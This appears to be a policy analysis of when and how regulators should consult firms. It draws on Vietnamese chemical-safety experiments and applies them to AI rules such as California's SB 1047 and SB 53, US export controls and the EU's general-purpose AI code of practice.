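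This narrow consultation led to an embarrassing mistake. The state firm used only chemicals whose fires water can put out, so the draft required water-based extinguishers everywhere. Many other firms used chemicals that needed a different kind of extinguisher, and they would have broken the law by buying it. Several of them pointed this out, and the committee corrected the draft.

The researchers give different counts of how many of the eleven clauses changed because of firms. In their appendix to the field experiment, they write that comments contributed directly to three changes, concerning showers and taps, protective shields between reactive chemicals, and the meaning of "operator position". In the second paper, Malesky and Taussig say that firms influenced eight. One change that they classify differently cut the minimum distance between welding and a chemical store from 20 metres to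 15. A firm had asked for a shorter distance where a wall stood in between, but the committee shortened it without requiring the wall. In the appendix, the researchers treat this as the committee's own decision, but in the second paper they count it among the changes that firms influenced.

In the second paper, the researchers asked whether such changes weaken protection. In 2015 they invited 488 firms in Ho Chi Minh City, far from the original consultation, to compare old and new versions of the clauses online, and managers at 121 firms replied. They asked some managers to think about business performance and others about worker safety. They also told some managers that the changes came from fellow firms and others that the changes came from chemical safety experts.

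Managers were 21 percent more likely to approve of a change that had really come from firms, even when they did not know its source. The preference appeared mainly among managers thinking about worker safety, while those thinking about business success showed no significant support for the changes. If firms had mostly used their comments to cut costs, we would expect the preference to appear mainly among managers thinking about business success.

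That is only partly reassuring, because the researchers rate three of the eight changes in their table as making the rule less safe, two as making it safer and three as neutral. Managers evidently approve of some changes that protect workers less, so a regulator needs an independent expert to check the concessions it makes, even when the firms asking for them are sincere.

The survey also tested whether a government could consult a few firms and win over the rest by telling them about the consultation. Managers who learned that fellow firms had taken part saw state regulation as less corrupt, but they did not think any better of the particular changes. The survey did not measure compliance.

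### Firms that speak and feel ignored

Asking for comments can also backfire. Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The danger of not listening to firms*, found that Vietnamese firms which helped design a regulation were more likely to comply only if they thought the government responded to their input. Participating firms that did not think so were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part. Some of these firms may have distrusted officials from the start, which could explain both why they felt ignored and why they broke the rules, so the finding is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial would provide.

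There is a hint of the same problem in the later field experiment. Within the participation group, firms that made usable comments were somewhat less likely to admit auditors than those that didn't. The gap is significant in only some versions of the analysis in the appendix, and firms chose whether to comment. Still, few of their suggestions had changed the rule, so the firms that commented had more reason to be disappointed than those that had put less into the consultation.

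The Duke Center for International Development, which worked on a pilot in Thailand, warns that firms consulted online are more likely to feel neglected because they never meet an official, and may turn against the regulator if the draft does not reflect their comments. Taussig and Malesky, in *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, also doubt whether the link between consultation and compliance survives when the whole process moves online. Their experiment included a personal visit to every firm, which few regulators could afford for every new rule.

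Timing also affects how fair people think a procedure is. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave students a task and a performance goal. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when they could no longer influence it, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say. A late consultation may therefore win some goodwill even when it cannot change the rule. But the students had little at stake, and a company that has already spent money preparing for a rule may be less forgiving.

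*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) compared what managers of Australian nursing homes thought of the inspection process with how well the homes later complied. It found only limited support for the theory that fair treatment improves compliance. Of the several aspects of fairness measured, only process control, the managers' sense that they could put their own side of the case, was associated with later compliance. Process control is the aspect closest to consultation, so the result suggests that a regulator should keep listening to firms after a rule takes effect. The study was not an experiment, so some other difference between the homes might explain the link.

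### The dispute over negotiated rulemaking

If a single chance to comment has a modest effect, a seat on the committee that writes the rule might have a larger one. American agencies began using negotiated rulemaking, which gives firms such a seat, in the 1980s, partly hoping that firms would not sue over rules they had agreed to. Lawsuits are a rough measure of whether firms see a rule as their own, since a firm that accepts a rule has little reason to challenge it in court.

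*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) found that negotiating rules had mostly failed to save time or prevent lawsuits. The Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, about as long as its other significant rules. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, compared with about a third of significant rules under the agency's main statutes. Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, but these results make it hard to claim that it prevents them.

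Harter had a stake in negotiated rulemaking because he had worked as a mediator and had done more than anyone to promote it. In *Assessing the Assessors* (2000), he argued that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly, partly by counting proceedings that were not completed negotiations, and that negotiation did save time when measured properly. He also thought the number of lawsuits was misleading on its own because challenges to negotiated rules tended to be narrower.

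Harter's second point is fair, since a dispute over one technical clause is much less serious than an attempt to overturn the whole rule. But the original promise was that agreement would keep the parties out of court, and a narrower lawsuit still breaks it.

Langbein and Kerwin (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation Versus Conventional Rule Making*, interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional rules at the same agency. Those who had negotiated said they learned more, and they rated both the process and the final rule more highly, as procedural justice theory would predict. But the agency had chosen which rules to negotiate, probably favouring those where agreement looked possible, and people who have spent months on a committee may be reluctant to call the result poor.

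None of this research measured what firms did once the rules were in force. It suggests that negotiation can leave participants more satisfied without making the rule quicker to write or safer from legal challenge. For an AI regulator, satisfaction alone may not justify the expense of negotiation, especially since small developers can least afford to send someone to months of meetings.

### From chemical stores to AI developers

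The Vietnamese firms were mostly small, unlike the companies that train the largest AI models. Fewer than a fifth had 50 or more employees. Consultation had its clearest effect on firms with 10 to 200 employees, where it raised access for auditors by 11.9 points and compliance by 8.0, according to Malesky and Taussig's appendix. Among firms with more than 200 employees, the estimated effect on compliance was negative. That estimate comes from a small number of firms and may be unreliable, but it doesn't support the idea that big companies comply better after a consultation.

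The difference by firm size makes sense if the firms that responded valued being consulted because it was unusual. Small firms in Vietnam believed that the state favoured large and well-connected ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ people to talk to governments, so another invitation is unlikely to change their opinion of a regulator. Small developers and those that publish open-weight models are more like the firms that responded in Vietnam. But a high compute threshold leaves these developers out, so the legitimacy effect should be strongest among the developers with the fewest obligations.

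At a large developer, the people who take part in a consultation are also further removed from those who carry out the rule. In a small Vietnamese factory, the manager who answered the questions could order a new extinguisher the next day. At a large AI developer, a policy team may write the comments while engineers count the compute and run the safety tests. Officials could narrow this gap by asking the engineers to attend, but a decision to delay a valuable release would probably still depend more on executives and investors.

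Developers with lawyers and lobbyists will also send many more detailed comments than the Vietnamese firms did, so their regulator will reject more comments and risk the resentment described in the 2017 study. The regulator shouldn't accept bad suggestions to avoid this, but it can explain its refusals, as the Vietnamese ministry did in its report to firms. That report had no detectable effect when the researchers sent it to firms that had not been consulted. Experienced lobbyists may expect to lose some arguments and resent it less than a factory owner would, but nobody has tested this.

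Malesky and Taussig measured compliance once, roughly a year after a single consultation, so their study doesn't show how repeated consultation affects compliance when rules change often. California's officials will review their definition of a frontier model every year, and by then developers will have seen how their earlier comments were handled. Repeated consultation could build trust if officials respond, or reduce it if they don't. The consulted firms also showed no improvement on clauses they had not discussed, which suggests that goodwill from one consultation may not carry over to the next version of a rule.

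The researchers chose a rule whose violations an auditor could easily see by checking for a washing basin or a warning sign. But an auditor walking through a laboratory cannot see whether a developer has honestly assessed a new model's risks. A developer may also admit outside evaluators but choose which version of the model they test and for how long. Access alone is therefore a less reliable sign of compliance in AI than it was in Vietnam, so a regulator should record what evaluators asked to see and what they received.

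The Vietnamese owners also had a personal reason to comply. Many worked on site, and a chemical fire could have killed them or destroyed their business. Malesky and Taussig caution that consultation may have less effect where the harm falls mainly on outsiders, as with pollution. A developer would suffer from a disaster caused by its model, but most of the victims could be people with no connection to the company. Goodwill is then a weaker safeguard, and the regulator has a greater need for inspections and penalties.

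A better rule is the benefit of consultation most likely to carry over to AI. The extinguisher mistake could easily recur if a regulator copied one leading developer's safety procedures into a duty for all developers. For example, a company that offers its model only through its own servers could obey a rule to withdraw it after an incident, but a company that has published the weights could not. Broad consultation would reveal such problems whether or not it made anyone feel respected. The Vietnamese experiment could not measure how much a better rule raises compliance, so that remains uncertain.

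Information about a rule should matter much less for the leading developers, whose lawyers will read a draft as soon as it is published. It could help a small developer that does not know it has crossed the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold, or a business user who has never heard of the rule. But even these firms may not comply more, since telling firms about the rule in the Vietnamese study more than doubled awareness without improving compliance.

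The effect of legitimacy is the hardest to predict. It may still influence small developers, and perhaps large developers' willingness to cooperate when the law gives them a choice. No one can repeat the Vietnamese experiment on the largest developers, because there are too few to divide into random groups. Regulators could try it on smaller ones by randomly choosing which to visit in person to discuss a draft rule, then comparing how many in each group allow an outside evaluation.

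## When to consult: before drafting, on a draft, or after the rule is issued

The Vietnamese labour ministry showed firms a draft. They could correct the clause on extinguishers, but the ministry had already decided to have a rule and chosen which hazards it would cover. Officials who ask earlier leave more open to change, though they tend to get vaguer answers, because people find it hard to comment without a text. Officials who ask after the rule has legal force get precise answers, often from firms that have already hired lawyers to fight it.

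### Before there is a draft

Before drafting begins, officials can still change the whole approach. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says in *Early Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (2021) that the alternatives worth discussing include a different method, a different level of strictness and no rule at all. Officials planning a rule for frontier models could still decide which developers it covers by revenue or test results instead of compute.

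People who comment this early often influence the outcome. *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development* (Naughton, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) analysed 36 rules from the US Department of Transportation and almost 500 comments. Each rule had begun with an advance notice, in which an agency describes a topic and asks questions before it proposes anything. Early commenters influenced the content of the later rules and helped to stop rules they didn't want.

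One of the researchers then studied private contact with officials on 19 transport rules that had also begun with an advance notice (Yackee 2012, *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*). Her team phoned people who had commented, and 133 agreed to take part. Almost 40 percent of those who answered the question said they had also contacted officials privately. The team compared what each person wanted (more regulation, less, or about the same) with the direction in which the agency moved. People with private contact had an estimated 82 percent chance of getting the direction they wanted, compared with 58 percent for people without it.

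Private contact seemed to matter most when agencies withdrew a rule. It raised the chance of success by 41 percentage points among the seven withdrawn rules and by 18 points among the twelve finished ones, though Yackee calls these estimates suggestive because the samples are small. The main result is also limited, because everyone who commented on a rule shared its outcome, so the study rests on 19 decisions, not 133. The study also counts a trivial cut in regulation the same as a drastic one, and officials may have talked most to people they already agreed with.

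Federal and state officials made up the largest group of people with private contact, while business accounted for 31 percent. Other agencies hear from a narrower group. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) studied the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for toxic air pollutants. It found that industry was in touch with the agency an average of 84 times before each proposal appeared, while public interest groups were largely absent, according to *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021). Those groups commented on 48 percent of the proposals after they were made public. As with the pollution standards, a few firms hold most of the data needed for AI rules, but several well-funded nonprofits also follow AI rules closely.

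Early access may also be worth a lot of money. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) tracked share prices in the minutes and hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 reform of US financial regulation. Shares in firms that had met with the Federal Reserve before a proposal did better after the announcement than shares in their most similar competitors that had not. Shares in firms that only sent comments did about as well as those in similar firms that stayed silent. Libgober warns that the meetings may not have caused the gains, since firms chose whether to seek meetings.

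Some of the banks' written requests were about the formula for a figure that their duties depended on. AI developers could make similar requests about compute. For example, a developer might ask officials not to count the operations it used to generate artificial training data. The change would look technical, but it could exempt that developer while a rival stayed above the threshold. Officials who hear such a proposal in a private meeting should ask the rival, a cloud firm and an independent researcher about it before they adopt it.

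ACUS recommends early consultation only for some rules. It is most useful when the agency knows little about the subject, the regulated conduct is new, the options need technical expertise, and the choice will be costly or controversial. All of these apply to a first rule on frontier models. Early consultation is less useful when the options are obvious or the subject is so obscure that outsiders have little to add. An agency with a close deadline must also weigh the harm of delay. A correction to an existing reporting form would rarely need early consultation.

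ACUS suggests that when an agency publishes a proposal, it describe the reasonable alternatives people put forward and explain why it rejected them. If a firm wants confidentiality, the agency can attribute the idea to "an industry representative" or to nobody. This would let outsiders see some of what happened in private. Yackee is more cautious about requiring agencies to record every early conversation, because people might then share less. A list of who met officials and on what subject, without trade secrets, seems a fair compromise for AI developers.

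Officials can tell that early consultation has failed when people raise basic objections for the first time after the proposal appears, or when the proposal closely follows one company's practice. The public has a harder time noticing when lobbyists have stopped a rule, because there may be no text to compare.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote two bills on frontier models. The governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April 2024 would also have set up a state body to oversee these models.

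Wiener published an outline in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill. He said he had gathered feedback from industry and others ever since, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. This counts against any criticism that he consulted too late. Technology companies became much more vocal from June 2024, after the bill had passed the Senate. Some may not have taken one senator's outline seriously until it looked likely to become law.

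Anthropic (2024) sent its detailed requests on 23 July, in a letter headed "support if amended". It wanted the state to penalise developers mainly for harm their models caused, rather than for inadequate precautions beforehand. It also opposed creating the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency. Wiener accepted much of this on 15 August, about two weeks before the legislative session ended. The amendments removed the new agency, limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, credits conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community for the changes, though his organisation was backing the bill.

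The amendments won over few developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes the letter, which listed both advantages and drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. The Assembly nevertheless passed it 49 to 15, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

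Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024). He objected mainly that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that this could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom announced the same day that he had recruited experts to help the state develop safeguards.

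The expert group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments on it and finished it in June. It recommended, among other things, that developers disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January with only whistleblower protections and a public computing project. In July, he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *What They Are Saying*, a September release from his office, presented the bill as carrying out the group's recommendations.

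Developers still asked for changes. OpenAI wanted the state to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a suitable agreement with the federal government. The final text partly met this request by letting California accept designated federal rules in place of its own for incident reports. The sponsors also made concessions on audits and the revenue threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill in early September, while TechNet and other trade groups remained opposed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and OpenAI and Meta then commented favourably.

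The early report probably helped, but SB 53 also demands much less of developers than SB 1047 did. Developers don't have to be able to shut a model down, and much of that bill's liability is replaced with publication and reporting requirements. Large developers were already doing some of this. A similar bill might have passed in 2024 without a report.

Governor Newsom's change of mind is also hard to trace to the developers. He had criticised SB 1047 for singling out large models, yet he signed SB 53, which singles them out too. He may have signed it because he had appointed the experts himself and would have found it awkward to reject their advice. In that case, the report gave the governor a greater sense of ownership than it gave the companies. Early consultation can help a bill by committing the person who must sign it, but that doesn't show that developers will follow the law more carefully.

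### On a published draft

Once there is a draft, everyone can respond to the same text at the same time, and a small developer can take part just by writing a letter. Agencies can still adjust numbers, definitions, deadlines and exemptions, but in the United States they seldom change the basic approach.

West (2004), in *Formal procedures, informal processes, accountability and responsiveness in bureaucratic policy making*, studied 42 rules and concluded that notice and comment has only a limited effect on how responsive agencies are. His interviews with officials, as Wagner and colleagues summarise them, suggest two reasons. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it has spent a long time on analysis and on getting its own staff to agree. A major change might also oblige it to ask for comments again. Wagner and colleagues also cite case studies by Golden in which comments changed the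 core of the policy in only one rule.

The second reason is that US courts can overturn a final rule that is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, that is, one that readers of the proposal could not have anticipated. Suppose an agency proposes to require reports from developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations and asks whether the number is right. It could probably settle on 5 × 10²⁵ without starting again. If comments persuaded it to select developers by revenue instead, which the proposal had never mentioned, it would be safer to publish a new proposal. Officials can therefore keep more options open by describing the alternatives in the proposal and asking about each.

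Comments are more effective on smaller points. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies changed a rule in response to more than half of the comments that only asked for clearer language, but much less often when comments asked for a change of policy. Clearer language matters a good deal in a compute rule because a developer needs to know whether to count an abandoned training run, and one unclear sentence could put two similar firms on opposite sides of the threshold.

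An agency should worry if it answers hundreds of comments and changes only the rule's wording, especially if many commenters raised the same policy objection. Repeated requests for more time are harder to interpret. Libgober found that many financial firms asked for delays, sometimes apparently as a stalling tactic, since a delayed rule may never take effect. But a fifty-person developer with no lawyers may need the extra month. Officials can ask anyone who wants more time what information they would use it to provide.

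#### The US proposal on reporting training runs

On 11 September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed requiring companies to report large training runs. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions on topics such as how they protected their model weights and what their safety tests had found.

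The bureau had run a pilot survey earlier in the year, so it already had some information from companies. It asked for comments on how often companies should report, how to collect and store the sensitive information, and whether the thresholds were right. Commenters had 30 days, until 11 October. The bureau thought that no more than about fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds.

President Biden's executive order called for these reports in October 2023, and the proposal appeared almost eleven months later. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further. Without a final text, nobody can say which comments would have changed the proposal.

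The bureau consulted in the right sequence. It ran a survey, published a draft with specific questions, and then allowed time for comments, but it ran out of time to finish the rule. Most of the delay came in the months before it published the draft, since a shorter comment period would have saved at most a few weeks. Even a finished rule might not have lasted, because the new president opposed the order behind it.

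#### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, made much larger changes to a draft. It published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Chinese academics and lawyers said several duties were unworkable. The regulator and six other government bodies published the final text on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

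| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with an exemption for research and internal use |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
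| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Security review before launch | All services to the public | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |

The draft would have put every provider in breach, because no developer can guarantee that a language model's output is always true. Several changes replaced that guarantee with a requirement to make an effort, which a company could meet. A regulator should want this kind of improvement from consultation. The exemption for research and internal use was a larger concession, since it removed some developers from the rule entirely. The regulator kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values", which suggests that it was willing to negotiate some requirements but not others.

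The regulator did not publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell how much companies' requests mattered. The ministries responsible for industry and for science also signed the final text, as did the national planning agency. They wanted a strong Chinese AI industry and may have obtained the same changes without public comments. By the end of August, Baidu and several other companies had opened chatbots to the public. This shows that they could launch under the final text, but not how well they followed it.

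The difference from the US evidence may lie partly in the law. Chinese courts do not strike down rules for departing too far from a draft, so the regulator could rewrite its text in two months without a second consultation. Comments could therefore change the rule more, but commenters had no right to an explanation when the regulator ignored them. US agencies must answer significant comments, but large changes are risky because the courts that enforce this duty can also strike down a rule that departs too far from its draft. A country designing a new procedure could try to get both benefits by letting regulators make large changes and requiring them to explain those changes.

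### After the rule has legal force

An agency that issues a rule before asking for comments can still amend or repeal any part of it, but changes are harder by then. Firms may have changed contracts or hired staff to comply, and officials must admit a mistake in public. The goal-setting experiment with students suggests that asking for comments this late can also win less goodwill.

Speed is the usual reason for consulting after a rule is issued, but export controls have a stronger one. If a government announces that it may restrict a chip in six months, foreign buyers have six months to stockpile it. Firms can also comment from experience once they have tried to follow a rule. Officials lose that benefit if they never ask for comments. Wagner and colleagues report that US agencies make about two-thirds of their revisions to existing rules without any formal opportunity to comment.

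The most important example for AI is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). The Commerce Department announced it as an interim final rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to take comments before issuing a rule. As Freifeld summarises it for Reuters, the rule sorted the world into three tiers: allies could receive unlimited AI chips, much of the world a limited number, and countries of concern none. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights from the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

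The department took public comments for 120 days, until 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. A cloud firm therefore had to plan data centres under the published terms and could not read the department's answers before those terms applied. If the department had closed comments in March, it could have corrected obvious errors before companies had to comply. Any agency that issues a rule before consulting can avoid this problem by leaving at least a month or two between the end of comments and the compliance date.

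Chip and cloud companies objected immediately. Ned Finkle, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the government had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and without proper legislative review. Ken Glueck of Oracle, which runs data centres around the world, had warned in early January that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry. He expected Chinese companies to take the lost business. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the government had rushed out a major change without meaningful industry input. Microsoft later asked the new administration to loosen the limits on middle-tier countries.

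Anthropic, by contrast, supported the rule in April 2025 and suggested making parts of it stricter, for example by lowering the number of chips that buyers in the middle tier could obtain without a licence.

On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would write a replacement. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the old one in the meantime.

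The department withdrew the replacement rule on 13 March 2026, before the public could comment on it. A government website had shown on 26 February that other agencies were reviewing it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) says the rule would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world. According to a document that Reuters saw, the government was considering allowing exports of 200,000 chips or more only if the buyer's country invested in US data centres or gave security guarantees. Freifeld reports that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments.

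A US official said the text had only been a draft. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to win the AI race while protecting national security. Companies and foreign governments had to follow events through leaked documents and changes to a website. The department could have published a short list of options and asked for comments without committing to any of them. Doing so might have shown it earlier where the opposition lay, but it might also have given foreign buyers a reason to stockpile chips.

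### Did late consultation sink the Diffusion Rule?

The department wrote the AI Diffusion Rule without public comment, and the companies most affected by it complained about this. The rule lasted four months. This fits the claim that late consultation weakens a rule, but other explanations fit at least as well.

One explanation is the change of government. The reporting proposal of September 2024 is a useful comparison because the same bureau wrote it under the same president. The bureau asked for comments before giving it legal force, and it still failed under the new administration. A rule with more consultation and a rule with less both failed within about four months of the inauguration, so the timing of consultation can't explain much of the difference between success and failure here. The new administration also withdrew its own draft in 2026, which suggests that chip exports are hard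 to agree on whoever is in power.

Another explanation for Nvidia's and Oracle's opposition is that the AI Diffusion Rule limited how many chips Nvidia could sell and where Oracle could build data centres. Earlier talks might have raised some of the limits or simplified the paperwork, but the rule would still have restricted sales, because that was its purpose. Anthropic's support for the rule makes this explanation more convincing than late consultation. Anthropic had the same late opportunity to comment as Nvidia, but it does not sell chips, and limits on foreign computing power could slow its foreign competitors.

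Foreign governments objected as well. Two members of the European Commission publicly criticised the rule on the day it was announced because it put some EU countries in the middle tier. When the Commerce Department rescinded the rule, it said the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These reasons came from an opponent of the rule and may be incomplete, but a lack of consultation with companies was not the main one. A longer comment period for US firms would have done little for governments that disliked their tier. Officials would have needed to talk to those governments before drawing up the list.

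Late consultation may still have made the rule easier to abolish. Few companies had helped shape it, so few had a reason to defend it to the new administration. If the department had spent 2024 negotiating with cloud firms, some might have preferred a rule they knew to an unknown replacement. No direct evidence supports this, and a year of open negotiation could just as easily have given opponents time to block the rule, as Yackee's study of withdrawn rules suggests.

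None of this shows whether companies would have complied, because the department rescinded the rule before most of its duties began. Their complaints are evidence about ownership, but firms often obey rules they dislike. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia criticised the controls and did not accept their purpose, but it complied with their wording by designing new chips that stayed just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later.

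## Consulting many parties at once: the EU code for general-purpose AI

The US Commerce Department wrote the AI Diffusion Rule without first showing the public a draft, whereas the European Commission admitted nearly 1,000 participants to the drafting process for its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts showed them three successive drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Even this early, broad consultation does not seem to have given every developer a sense of ownership, since Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. Members of the European Parliament also complained that the text favoured developers.

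### How the drafting worked

The AI Act states the duties of model providers in general terms and leaves much of the detail to the code. Article 56, reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, puts the AI Office in charge of getting the code written. The office, which is the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, may invite all providers and the relevant national authorities to take part, while civil society, academics and other interested parties "may support the process". Providers therefore had a somewhat stronger legal claim to take part than these other groups. But the office must also aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's needs, including those of people affected by AI.

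The code is voluntary, but Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A provider that disliked the drafts had to consider that the Commission's rules might be worse.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the procedure, which another regulator could copy:

1. At the end of July 2024, the AI Office invited interested parties to apply to take part. It also held a public consultation, which closed in September.
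2. The office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office selected them for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and sought a mix of genders and regions.
3. On 30 September, the office brought the participants together online in a plenary. They worked in four groups, which covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce that risk, and its governance inside companies.
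4. On 23 October, the chairs held the first workshop reserved for model providers. They held more in later drafting rounds.
5. The chairs published a draft, met the working groups online, took written comments and revised the text. They also briefed national governments and members of the European Parliament.
6. After comments on the third draft closed, the chairs prepared the final text. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assessed whether it was adequate.

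The chairs reported how many written responses they had received by the time they published the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Stage | Opened or published | Written comments due | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First consultation | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Late November 2024 | 354 |
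| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Comments still open when the chairs gave the other figures |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The chairs had planned to publish the third draft in mid-February but needed until March, and the final text came ten weeks late. Providers then had 23 days to study it before their duties under the Act began.

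### What happened to particular provisions

The chairs made many changes between drafts but did not publish who had requested each one, so outsiders have had to work it out from lobbying papers, public complaints and the drafts themselves. Four provisions show how much outsiders can establish this way.

#### Performance indicators

Article 56 provides for key performance indicators "as appropriate". An indicator might be the share of serious incidents that a provider reported on time, which would let the AI Office check whether a commitment had achieved anything. The chairs added indicators to the second draft, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) called them preliminary examples. In the third draft, the chairs replaced the indicators with stronger reporting commitments, and they told participants not to expect indicators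 in the final text.

The chairs credited feedback for their revisions in general but did not say who wanted the indicators removed. According to MediaLaws, when the Commission assessed the final code in August 2025, it accepted the lack of indicators because implementation was at an early stage and providers differed in capacity. The Commission encouraged participants to consider developing some later. The chairs may well have been right that nobody yet knew what to measure, but without indicators the AI Office will find it harder to tell which commitments are having an effect.

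#### The list of systemic risks

The second draft would have required providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, but only to consider additional risks. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to the optional list. Providers would have to examine a risk on that list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

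Members of the European Parliament objected that same month in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They said the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports. Civil society organisations also protested.

The chairs then made some concessions. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed a wider range of systemic risks in the final text, including risks to fundamental rights. It had pressed for this change itself. However, its description is general and does not establish that every provider must now assess discrimination.

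#### Outside assessors

The first draft called for outsiders to assess the riskiest models. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the Disruptive Competition Project and published by the technology trade group CCIA, objected that lawmakers had rejected this idea when they negotiated the Act. It also argued that too few outsiders could do the work in time. Illinois legislators later had to investigate the same concern when they considered yearly audits.

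In the second draft, the chairs added a decision tree that limited outside assessment before release to a small set of cases. They also stated that such assessment was not official approval of a model. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says this was probably the draft's most notable concession to industry. Groups worried about extreme risks from AI still wanted outside assessment to be compulsory, and Caroli notes that Anthropic's chief executive agreed. The final code requires it for some models.

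#### Copyright

Early drafts would have required providers to investigate whether datasets they obtained from others complied with copyright. Google and Microsoft said this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

In the final text, signatories still make firm promises to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, not to get around paywalls, and to respect robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can state what crawlers may collect. CCIA said the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse since the third draft, while Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, said lawmakers had secured important copyright protections. The text had probably moved towards rights holders, since both sides thought so.

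Other changes went against the industry. In the first draft, providers had to reassess their safety frameworks every year. The second draft changed this to every six months and added a request that they tell the authorities how they had acquired the rights to their training data.

The companies therefore didn't get everything they wanted, although they did well between the second and third drafts. The evidence that their lobbying caused particular changes is circumstantial. On discrimination and copyright, companies asked for changes that were later made, but the chairs had 336 responses to the second draft, and others may have asked for the same things. A public log of requests and decisions would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

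### The complaint about privileged access

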